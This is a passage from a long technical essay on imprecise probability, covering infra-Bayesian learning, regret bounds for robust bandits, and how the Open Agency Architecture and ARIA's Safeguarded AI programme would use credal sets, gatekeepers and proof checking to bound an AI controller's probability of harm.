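Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had removed the reversal in 2003 by requiring the credal set to be rectangular, meaning that it includes every combination of a probability for the news and a probability for what follows it. For the urn, this means combining any chance of yellow from 0 to 2/3 with any chance from 1/3 to 1 that a non-yellow ball is red. The chance of drawing red can then be anything from 1/9 to 1. The bet on black or yellow therefore has a lower probability of 0, so she prefers red or yellow from the start. Her choices are consistent, but the set no longer fixes the chance of red at the 1/3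 she knew it to be.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 that the update should depend on the plan the decision-maker had made before seeing the evidence. Infra-Bayesianism's approach is similar, although it grew out of a problem in machine learning.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Its strongest guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is on the list. If the true environment is on the list and has a prior probability above zero, the learner's predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows.

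*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows what can go wrong otherwise. A learner assumes that a sequence of heads and tails comes from a coin of unknown bias and predicts it with Laplace's rule. If heads and tails alternate, the prediction settles at 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation. If the sequence is instead one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the rule ends each run by giving a probability of about 2/3 to the side whose run is about to end. Each run is twice as long as the last, so the learner stays wrong longer each time.

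Realizability is hard to defend for an agent in the real world. In the founding essay *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy point out that the world contains the learner itself and possibly agents more complex than it. A learner can't exactly model something that takes more computation than it has. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe a related difficulty with games in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Two players, Alice and Bob, each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. But a strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, in which case at least one player's assumption is false.

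A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner can identify a hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose a hidden function reports either the size of the largest group of nodes in a network that are all linked, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are very hard to compute in general, but one query can tell them apart, because a fully linked network of *n* nodes gives *n* in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such examples are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that people can write down and feasibly learn would contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, although it leaves open how much harm a good approximation does in a particular problem.

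Infra-Bayesianism uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. Diffractor and Vanessa's example is "every other bit is a 0". This hypothesis is a credal set containing every distribution over sequences in which the even-numbered bits are 0, with no constraint on the odd bits. Suppose a learner can bet on each bit or pass, winning $1 for a correct guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. If the hypothesis is true, betting on 0 in even rounds and passing in odd ones earns $1 every two rounds, whatever the odd bits are.

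Suppose a partial hypothesis predicts only that every even bit is 0. A Bayesian could complete it by treating the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin, but this can make the learner worse at predicting the even bits. Suppose the even bits are all 0 and the odd bits turn out to be 1 for a long time. A rival hypothesis gives each odd bit a 99% chance of being 1 and each even bit only a 90% chance of being 0. It assigns each observed pair of bits a probability of 0.891, against 0.5 for the completed hypothesis. Bayes' rule therefore moves the learner towards the rival, even though the rival is worse at predicting the even bits. The partial hypothesis makes no prediction about the odd bits, so they can't count against it.

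The learner judges each policy by its lowest expected reward over the credal set and chooses the policy for which this is highest, a rule called maximin. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a bettor, Bob, and an opponent who can predict his answers. The opponent asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Bob gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he thinks each bet is favourable. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time the opponent can choose one he will get wrong. Bob therefore loses 47.5 cents on average (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1). An infra-Bayesian bettor whose credal set leaves the opponent's choice open refuses to bet, because the lowest expected reward from betting is negative.

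Bob's trouble comes from leaving out a possibility, and a Bayesian who allowed for such an opponent could also refuse the bet. The advantage of the credal set is that the bettor doesn't have to model how the opponent chooses.

### Keeping the value of branches not taken

Diffractor and Vanessa found that sets of probability distributions were not enough for consistent updating. In their example, a learner sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

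Saying "tails" every time earns an average of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while matching the coin earns 1 and 0.25. The maximin plan is therefore to always say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the learner updates each environment separately, either answer earns 0 in the worst case. Maximin then ranks the two answers equally and no longer gives a reason to follow the plan.

The remedy is to remember what the plan would have earned had the coin landed tails. Weighted by the probability of tails, this is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These constants go into the comparison:

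| Answer when the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The learner says "tails", as planned.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the general rule. Each element of the set is a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and a constant *b*, and it gives a reward function *f* the value

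λE_μ(*f*) + *b*

The initial distributions have λ = 1 and *b* = 0. When the learner observes an event *L*, each element changes as follows:

(λμ, *b*) → (λμ_L, *b* + λE_μ(*f* outside *L*))

Here μ_L is the part of μ inside *L*, without rescaling. The new term is the expected reward from the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. A final step rescales the whole set at once, so that a reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. If there is only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

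Not rescaling each distribution separately preserves information about how well each one predicted the evidence. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, their scales are now 0.5 and 0.01.

The rule also prevents the reversal with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the prize is $100 and the probability of black is *p*. After the news that the ball isn't yellow, the value of each bet still includes 100(2/3 − *p*) for the yellow balls that would have won. Betting on black adds 100*p*, so the total is $66.67 whatever *p* is. Betting on red adds $33.33, so the total is 100(1 − *p*), which could be as low as $33.33. She therefore stays with black and keeps the known 2/3 chance of winning, which she would lose under rectangularity.

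The updated state then depends on the rewards and the plan as well as the evidence. The prize she would have won on a yellow ball still affects her choice after she learns that the ball isn't yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would count this as the sensitivity to sunk costs they object to. A defender can answer that if she ignores that prize, she ends up with a plan she had judged worse.

Consistency doesn't prevent inertia. If the credal set admits every crash rate, any plan to sell insurance, even one that first waits for 38 quiet years, has a negative expected value at some of those rates. The maximin plan is therefore never to sell, and the new rule makes the investor keep to it. To avoid inertia, a learner has to treat uncertainty about which hypothesis is true differently from the uncertainty within each hypothesis.

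### What the regret bounds promise

Learning theorists make this separation by measuring regret. A bandit problem is a series of rounds in which a learner chooses an action and sees an outcome. In the imprecise version, a hypothesis *h* assigns each action *x* a credal set *h*(*x*), and nature may pick any distribution from it, differently in every round and in response to the learner's past choices. If *h*\* is the true hypothesis, the best guaranteed reward per round is

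*V*\* = max over *x* of [min over P in *h*\*(*x*) of E_P(reward)]

The learner's regret after *T* rounds is *TV*\* minus its expected total reward. Low regret means that it does almost as well as if it had known *h*\*, but not nature's choices, from the beginning. If regret grows no faster than √*T*, the average shortfall per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*, so a hundred times as many rounds make the bound on it ten times smaller.

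*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves a bound of this order, up to logarithmic factors, for every hypothesis in a suitable class. One of its examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The expected number of trips from one neighbourhood is constant but unknown, and residents divide those trips unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The learner can find the constant from data without having to predict how residents divide their trips.

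The bound requires each hypothesis to constrain only the average outcome of each action, through linear equations in which a finite number of unknown parameters also appear linearly. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too abruptly with it. The bound becomes weaker as the number of parameters grows.

The investor's nine-to-one ratio of calm years to ordinary falls is an equation, and Kosoy's framework can handle an unknown ratio of that kind. The theorem doesn't cover her 5% limit on a crash, because that is an inequality. Kosoy reports that simple problems with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. Without the limit, the best guaranteed reward is the zero she gets from abstaining, so she can achieve zero regret by never selling anything.

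In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) allow any closed convex credal sets, including ones defined by inequalities. They define a quantity that measures how hard it is to earn a good reward while also gathering information that separates the hypotheses. If the learner can estimate well enough, how fast this quantity shrinks determines whether regret can grow as a power of *T* with exponent below 1. They obtain bounds of order √*T*, again up to logarithms, for linear problems and for repeated episodes in an environment with finitely many states. Their algorithms aren't computationally efficient.

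Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner's guarantee is then the one from the most favourable true hypothesis. If the probability of a crash is at most 1% every year, the hypotheses "at most 1%" and "at most 5%" are both true. Hedging guarantees 0.346 million a year under the 1% limit and 0.13 million under the 5% limit. The yearly average of a learner with low regret on both hypotheses must therefore approach at least 0.346 million.

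Kosoy and Pathak found a learner for one linear case that runs in polynomial time with regret of order √*T*, up to logarithms. A simpler version keeps a set of possible average outcomes and plays one action for a block of *n* rounds, choosing the action with the best worst case over that set. The block's average is accurate to about 1/√*n*. If the average is as expected, the block adds at most about √*n* to the regret, and there are about *T*/*n* such blocks. Otherwise the block may add as much as *n*, but the learner then enlarges its set, which happens only about log *n* times. The best block length gives a total regret of about *T*^(2/3). Ending the surprising blocks early reduces this to √*T*. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement and that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix.

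The method requires the sets of actions and outcomes to be balls. Probabilities over a list such as calm, fall and crash naturally form a simplex instead. If the outcome set is a simplex, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. This wouldn't matter with three states, but it could in a model with thousands.

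Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no state carried between rounds. They report that its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical learning agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. This is encouraging evidence that the mathematics can run on a computer, but weaker evidence of practical value, because the agent was designed to improve worst-case performance.

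For crashes, the main problem is that low regret does not guarantee safety. Kosoy's learner judges each hypothesis by its worst case, but then optimistically acts on the surviving hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward. In the investor's problem, the same rule would favour a limit of 0.5% over one of 5%. Under the lower limit, selling unhedged has the highest lower expectation, 0.45 million, so the learner would sell unhedged until crashes had refuted the hypothesis. Each crash could cost 50 million. The regret bound allows for these losses because they are few compared with *T*. It also assumes that a firm ruined in one round can play the next unaffected.

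### Does a prior remain?

Partial hypotheses weaken realizability, but Kosoy and Pathak state that the known class must still contain a true hypothesis, even if only a partial one. A modeller can always ensure this by including the vacuous hypothesis, which rules nothing out, but this guarantees only the highest payoff achievable in the worst case.

An imprecise learner can still put weights on its hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining hypotheses. A classical mixture averages them using prior weights, while a Knightian mixture takes their union without weights and evaluates it by the worst case. A learner that puts all its hypotheses into a Knightian mixture has one large credal set and may face inertia again. With a classical mixture, evidence can favour one hypothesis over another, as in ordinary Bayesian learning.

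Appel and Kosoy's estimation method makes the weights explicit. It works like a betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth. The bettor makes money when its hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from it. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The method sets the predictions so that total wealth stays constant, which limits how much any bettor can win and therefore how wrong the predictions can be. The initial wealth is a prior. For *N* hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy give each bettor a share of 1/(2*N*), and the accumulated prediction error is then at most

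ln(2*N*/δ)

with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this is about 10.6 for a thousand hypotheses and 17.5 for a million. Equal shares are also a choice, since they depend on how the modeller divides the possibilities into hypotheses.

Kosoy's 2024 algorithm and the one in Kosoy and Pathak's paper use no such weights. The first eliminates hypotheses that the data contradict, and the second tracks which average outcomes seem possible. Users of both algorithms still choose the class of hypotheses and an optimistic way of acting before the evidence can distinguish between the hypotheses.

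Infra-Bayesianism therefore removes the need for probabilities inside a partial hypothesis, but the choice of prior weights across hypotheses is still partly subjective. A poor choice does less harm when data are plentiful, because the regret bounds hold for every hypothesis in the class and the prior mainly affects how long learning takes. Data on crashes are scarce, so a poor choice matters more there. Under ordinary Bayes' rule, a year with a crash multiplies the odds of a 5% yearly crash rate against a 0.5% rate by ten, and each year without one reduces them slightly. Someone who starts at a thousand to one against the higher rate needs at least three crashes to reach even odds.

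## How would automated world modelling use imprecise probability?

A firm that learns the crash rate from its own crashes may not survive the first one. Credal sets can also help before anyone acts. A computer can check a plan against every distribution that a world model has not ruled out, and reject the plan if harm is too likely under any of them. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the Open Agency Architecture, by the software engineer David Dalrymple, better known online as davidad.

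### The Open Agency Architecture

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explains the proposal and was written after discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread it. The proposal aims to build an AI system that would help end the period in which advanced AI threatens a catastrophe, without causing one itself. The system would act only on plans that people and computers had checked in advance.

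First, language models almost as capable as people at most intellectual work would write a formal world model from scientific knowledge. Kolly and Segerie mention a review of two million papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information. People would check the model line by line, and a version-control system like those programmers use would record every change and who approved it. Other language models would help people state requirements, mostly prohibitions such as not raising anyone's chance of dying, because the aim is to avoid a catastrophe rather than to describe everything people want.

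Next, a learning program would train inside the world model until it had a good policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. A model checker, a program that proves facts about other programs, would then try to prove that the policy respects every prohibition with a probability in a stated interval. People would also examine the policy in other ways, such as by trying to make it misbehave. They would use it only after these checks, and only for a limited time. The main policy might run for a week and the narrow policies it directs for a minute each, after which people could start again.

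The world model would be a collection of models at different scales. A robot running a chemistry experiment needs a model of the chemistry, because the experiment might explode, but a robot tidying a room doesn't. Where scientists have competing theories, the collection would include them all. For each state, the world model would give a set of probability distributions over the next state, whereas an ordinary simulator gives only one. The plan borrows these sets from infra-Bayesianism, along with the practice of judging a policy by its worst case.

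### A crash beside Black-Scholes

Kolly and Segerie defend the use of sets with an example from finance. An analyst of share prices can apply Black-Scholes, they write, but must also allow for a black swan crisis, to which nobody can assign a probability. Using a set removes the subjective step of judging how likely each theory is, which makes it possible to automate the modelling. They add that the method helps with known unknowns but does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns.

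They evidently mean the Black-Scholes assumption about prices, not the option formula. A crisis that the modeller has already written down is a known unknown rather than a black swan in Taleb's sense, but their argument doesn't require a black swan.

With no limit on the probability of a crash, the insurance seller who follows maximin abstains, as before. But a safety check can still distinguish between selling with and without a hedge. Suppose the check requires the probability of losing more than $10 million to be below 1%. Selling unhedged loses $50 million in a crash, so it fails the check unless somebody can show that the probability of a crash is below 1%. Selling with the hedge loses at most $5 million, so it passes whatever the probability of a crash.

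This works because the hedged plan can withstand a crash. If the hedge fails in one crash out of ten, the probability of a large loss is a tenth of the probability of a crash. The plan then passes only if someone can justify an upper bound below 10% on the probability of a crash, so the modeller can no longer leave that probability unspecified.

The claim about automation is too strong. A program can assemble an unweighted set of theories more easily than a weighted list, because it can add each new theory without revising anything else, and the order of discovery doesn't matter. But each addition can widen the bounds and never narrow them. Suppose nine papers put a machine's fault probability between 1% and 3% per step, while a tenth paper of doubtful quality puts it at 30%. Over ten steps, the upper bound on the probability of a fault is 26.3% with the nine papers alone and 97.2% with the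 tenth included.

Without weights, someone has to either include the tenth paper or exclude it entirely. A Bayesian could give it a weight of 1%, which would raise the probability from 26.3% to only 27.0%. Dropping the weights therefore shifts the subjective judgement from how much weight each theory gets to which theories to admit.

Wrongly including a theory in the set is also easier to notice than wrongly leaving one out. A bad theory widens the bounds, and someone will ask why. If a theory is missing, the bounds are narrower and more plans pass, so nobody has a reason to look. The plan therefore depends heavily on the people who audit the model.

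### A bound for every admitted condition

Dalrymple later became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the thesis of a programme to which ARIA committed £59 million. Its central requirement is that an AI system may be deployed only if

for every *C* in *I*, P(the trajectory is unsafe, given *C*) ≤ *p*%

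Here *I* is a possibly infinite family of starting conditions for the system, and the trajectory is the sequence of states that follows. In terms of credal sets, the requirement limits the upper probability of harm. Dalrymple contrasts this requirement with the usual tests of AI models, in which evaluators ask the model a finite list of questions and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. Such a test can reveal a problem, but a good result is weak evidence about questions not on the list.

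A "gatekeeper" would enforce the requirement. Powerful AI systems would search for a proof that a controller is safe, and a much simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI systems. However, even a correct proof guarantees nothing in the real world if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, which would be written in a language that both people and proof-checkers can read.

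Dalrymple also wanted that language to express Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". A monad here is a rule for chaining uncertain steps. With ordinary probabilities, the rule is to average the distributions for the next step, weighted by the probabilities of the current states. Dalrymple's rule would let each step return a set of distributions. A modeller could then write that a fair coin decides something, that a fault has a probability between 1% and 3%, and that an operator may press either of two buttons. A program could combine all three statements.

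One of his example specifications requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that anyone is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI controller had done nothing. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, even when it lets people come to harm, so the rule doesn't require the AI system to help anyone.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a wider family of approaches with the same three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model must cover every potential effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, overestimate what could happen. The paper ranks world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds. At level 3, experts fully audit models that machine learning may have helped to write.

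The clearest proposed use for Knightian uncertainty is in modelling people. A model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be a very advanced AI system, and probably nobody could interpret it. One proposal is to list the ways a person might behave and have the verifier check the specification for each one. For example, a check on a self-driving car could cover a pedestrian who stops, one who walks on and one who turns back, without assigning probabilities to them. Omitting probabilities is easier to defend here than for a crash, because slowing down can often make the car safe in all three cases.

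Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be in areas where scientists broadly agree on how things work and where small differences in the starting state don't ruin the prediction. He suggested balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. Financial crashes were not an early target, since stock markets are unlikely to meet either requirement.

### The change of direction in 2025

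In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained why the programme had stopped choosing a team for its machine-learning strand, which was to train AI systems to write world models and find proofs. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA decided to widen the set of tools that such models could use.

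ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. A further reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, is that the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface, based on the hypothesis that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, is its director.

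Ammann published version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis in May 2026. She moved the £18 million meant for machine learning to the tools, and judged a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The mathematical aims are almost unchanged. The modelling language should still accommodate Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and specifications may still limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Ammann also lists moving from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic models" as one of the frontiers the applications should push.

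Her thesis also lists macroeconomic modelling as a possible scientific application. She writes that the causes in such fields are uncertain, so it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. Consistency is a much weaker guarantee than a bound on harm, but a more believable one for anything that resembles a market crash.

ARIA has since announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. Knightian uncertainty is simpler to handle in this field. To prove that a program never reveals a password, a verifier considers every input an attacker might send, without needing to know how likely each one is. This is a vacuous model of the attacker, but it doesn't lead to paralysis because a well-written program can be safe for all inputs. Success in these projects would show that AI systems can write large proofs, but it would provide little evidence about handling uncertain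 probabilities.

### How does a checker compute the bound?

A Markov decision process is a model with states, actions and a probability for each next state, given the current state and the action. An interval Markov decision process replaces each of these probabilities with a lower and an upper limit. A robust Markov decision process also allows other kinds of credal set.

Suppose a controller runs a machine for ten steps, and the probability of a fault in each step is between 1% and 3%. Let *U*ₙ be the highest probability of at least one fault in the next *n* steps, given that the machine is working now. Then *U*₀ = 0 and

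*U*ₙ = max [*q* + (1 − *q*)*U*ₙ₋₁], over all *q* from 0.01 to 0.03

The first term is the probability of a fault in this step, and the second is the probability of no fault in this step but one later. The expression rises with *q*, so the maximum is always at *q* = 3%. This gives 3% for one step, 5.91% for two and 8.73% for three. For ten steps it gives 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26.3%. Taking the minimum each time gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

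If the specification allows a fault probability of at most 20%, the gatekeeper rejects the controller. The controller may still be adequate, since it would pass if the per-step probability were 1% or 2%. The rejection means only that the model doesn't contain enough information to prove the controller safe.

The same calculation can choose between actions. Suppose a slower backup controller has a well-measured fault probability of 2% per step.

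| Controller | Fault probability per step | Over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 1% to 3% | 9.6% to 26.3% |
| Main, with a best guess | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Backup | 2% | 18.3% |

A modeller who relied on the best guess would use the main controller, but a checker that minimises the worst case picks the backup, which also meets the 20% limit. When a policy can switch between controllers, the program works backwards from the last step. In each state, it finds the worst distribution for each action and chooses the action with the best worst case.

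Finding the worst distribution takes slightly more work when there are more than two possible next states. Suppose an electricity grid is running normally. Over the next hour, the probability is 90–98% that it stays normal, 2–10% that it becomes strained and 0–2% that it blacks out. The checker has already calculated that the highest probability of a later blackout is 5% from the normal state and 20% from the strained one.

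It first gives each outcome its minimum, which uses up 92%. It then assigns the remaining 8% to the worst outcomes first. A blackout takes 2%, its maximum, and the strained state takes the other 6%, which brings it to 8%. The highest probability of a blackout is therefore

0.90 × 5% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 100% = 8.1%

The strained state stays below its 10% limit because the normal state must keep at least 90%. The procedure needs only a sort and a few additions for each state and action, so it takes little compute as long as the model has few enough states to visit one by one.

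For models with too many states, a certificate can replace the visit to each one. Suppose a battery is ten degrees below a dangerous temperature. Each minute it warms by one degree with some probability *q*, which may change but never exceeds 1/3, and otherwise cools by one degree. Define *B* = 2^(−*k*), where *k* is the number of degrees left before the danger point. *B* equals 1 when the battery reaches that point. One minute later, its expected value is

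*q* × 2*B* + (1 − *q*) × *B*/2 = *B*(0.5 + 1.5*q*)

which is never more than *B* as long as *q* is at most 1/3. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average has a probability of at most its starting value of ever reaching 1. The battery starts at 2⁻¹⁰, so the probability that it ever overheats is at most about 0.1%, however long it runs and however *q* varies within its limits.

Finding a suitable *B* can be very hard, but checking this one takes a line of algebra. Mathematicians call this kind of certificate a supermartingale, and it is one of the kinds that Dalrymple and Ammann want AI systems to search for. It suits a gatekeeper because nobody has to trust the system that does the hard work of finding it.

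### Is it the same unknown twice?

In the ten-step example, it makes no difference whether the fault probability is one unknown number or a new one at each step. A higher probability is worse at every step, so the worst case is a fault probability of 3% throughout. The distinction matters when a higher probability is bad at one step and good at another.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, θ, is between 0.2 and 0.8. In two tosses, the probability of heads followed by tails is θ(1 − θ). If θ can change between the tosses, the probability is θ₁(1 − θ₂).

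| Assumption | Lowest probability of heads, then tails | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| One coin, one unknown bias | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The bias may change between tosses | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A coin with a fixed bias can't favour heads on the first toss and tails on the second. The gap between assuming a fixed bias and allowing it to change grows as the model gets longer. For ten tosses that alternate between heads and tails, the highest probability is about 0.1% if the bias is fixed and 10.7% if it can change between tosses. If this sequence were the harmful event and the limit on its probability were 1%, the plan would pass under the first assumption and fail under the second.

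The usual algorithm for interval Markov decision processes uses the second assumption. It works backwards one step at a time, so it has to pick the worst distribution separately for each state and step. This is the rectangularity that Epstein and Schneider required for consistent updating. Rectangularity makes the calculation fast, and the bound is safe because it also covers the case of a coin with a fixed bias. But the bound can be much too high, as it was when the option seller priced the two calls in a spread separately. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

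A checker can recover some of the lost precision by splitting the range. If it divides the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 into six bands of 0.1 and bounds each one separately, the worst bands, 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.6, each give an upper bound of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. This is much closer to the true maximum of 0.25 than the bound of 0.64 obtained without splitting. But splitting ten unknowns this way would produce 6¹⁰ combinations of bands, or about 60 million.

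The order of a program's steps can also change its answer. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and lets nature pick "heads" or "tails", with no probability on the choice. If nature picks first, the probability of a match is exactly 1/2. If the coin lands first, nature can always match it or never match it, so the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Neither step uses the other's result, so a modeller would expect to be able to swap them. This matters when different people write the parts of a world model, since a weather model and a model of electricity demand should give the same answer whichever runs first.

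A monad is commutative if independent steps can swap places without changing the result. The standard monad for imprecise probability, which uses convex sets of distributions, isn't commutative, and it is one of the three monads that Dalrymple gave as patterns for his single formalism. In *Compositional Imprecise Probability*, Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton propose to fix this by giving every Knightian choice a name. The program then produces one ordinary distribution for each way of settling the named choices. Dalrymple and colleagues list the paper among the existing work on this kind of uncertainty.

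The highest probability of heads and then tails is 0.25 if both tosses refer to the same named bias, and 0.64 if they refer to two differently named biases. In the matching example, the named choice does not depend on the coin, so the probability of a match is 1/2 in either order. A modeller who wants the choice to depend on the coin can use one name for the choice after heads and another for the choice after tails.

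Someone still has to decide which unknowns are the same. Two parts of a world model might both depend on how quickly households buy electric cars, while the papers behind them describe it in different terms. Giving one unknown two names is safe but makes the bound higher than necessary, whereas using one name for two different unknowns can make it too low. For example, a modeller might report 0.25 when the correct figure is 0.64. An AI system that writes models should therefore use separate names unless it can justify sharing one.

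Dalrymple's specification of harm needs a shared name because it compares what happens when the controller acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing, under the same resolution of the unknowns. Suppose a market crash, with a probability between 0 and 5%, would harm someone, and the controller has no influence on markets. If the two cases share the crash, the person is harmed in both or in neither, so the probability that the controller caused the harm is zero. If a checker instead chose the crash probability separately for each case, it could choose 5% when the controller acts and 0 when it doesn't. The harmless controller would then appear to exceed the limit of 10⁻⁴ by a factor of 500.

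Names don't remove uncertainty about how random events are connected, which was the difficulty with the two markets that might crash together. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a redundant component, such as a second sensor on a car, makes a joint failure much less likely if the failures are independent. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the second sensor adds nothing to the guarantee.

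### Could anyone build such a model?

The plan depends on Kolly and Segerie's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that people can build a simulation good enough that a policy which behaves well in it will also behave well in the real world. They concede that this might require a large part of all human knowledge, and that nobody knows how much of the biosphere and civilisation the simulation would need to include.

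They answer that the model can leave out whole sciences. It doesn't need advanced physics, for instance, because a verified AI system would avoid risky physics experiments. Dalrymple thought the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of the essay found this very implausible, and doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe. Kolly and Segerie's comparison with games such as *Microsoft Flight Simulator* doesn't help much, because a game can be detailed and convincing without being accurate enough to support a proof about the real world.

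Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. The formula is sound, but it needs a justified number for the chance that the model is wrong, which a modeller lacks for an event like a crash.

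They also argue that good world models are possible, because an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must have one. But a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every way harm could occur. Lastly, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound will be tight enough to use.

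The amount of computation needed is a separate obstacle. A model with 20 parts, each with ten states, has 10²⁰ possible states, far too many to check one by one. Kolly and Segerie report that the largest neural networks that programs could verify grew from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. They add that model checking for systems that learn by trial and error worked only in simple environments, and they were unsure whether it would scale within a few years.

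Checking the parts separately can help because if each of the 20 parts fails with a probability of at most 0.1%, the probability that any of them fails is at most 2%, however the failures are related. This bound is looser than one from checking the parts together whenever they share an unknown or back each other up.

The auditors must also understand what they are auditing. Kolly and Segerie quote Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood the infra-Bayesian sequence. An auditor may not need to understand it fully, since an engineer can judge whether a fault probability of 1% to 3% is reasonable without knowing the theory behind the calculation. But she could easily miss a subtler mistake, such as the use of one name for two different unknowns. Ammann's thesis includes work on tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

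The later reviewer also complained that Dalrymple had funded mathematical foundations instead of small prototypes. The reviewer expected such prototypes to fail and thought it better to find out early. Kolly and Segerie had suggested some, including a toy infra-Bayesian version of the video game *Super Mario*, and noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet run any infra-Bayesian simulation. Aryal and colleagues have since built their small agent, but the problems it faces carry no state from one round to the next, so it is far simpler than a world model.

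ARIA did pay for work on applications. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the UK were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. One team, which studies the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. ARIA says the team is working with companies to build and test AI systems. The decision to cancel the second round for physical systems makes the programme less likely to produce a deployed controller with a proven bound on harm before it ends in late 2027.

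ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Staton's project on categorical probability as active and Kosoy's on learning theory as closed, but gives no reason for the closure. ARIA asked the theory teams for a single, dissertation-length definition of languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and proofs. Those languages will need a way to record whether two unknowns are the same.

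## Could a single probability distribution do the same work?

If a modeller didn't leave the probabilities of her unknowns open, she wouldn't have to track which unknowns are the same. A Bayesian gives every unknown a distribution, with a joint distribution for any that may be connected, and computes one expected value for each plan. She can then rank every pair of plans and, as Good proved, never has a reason to avoid free information. Many Bayesians also argue that anyone who won't settle on a single distribution is irrational, and their best-known arguments for this are about bets.

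### Sure losses and refused gains

An investor who pays $60 for a ticket on a crash and $60 for one on no crash is sure to lose $20, since exactly one of the tickets will pay $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

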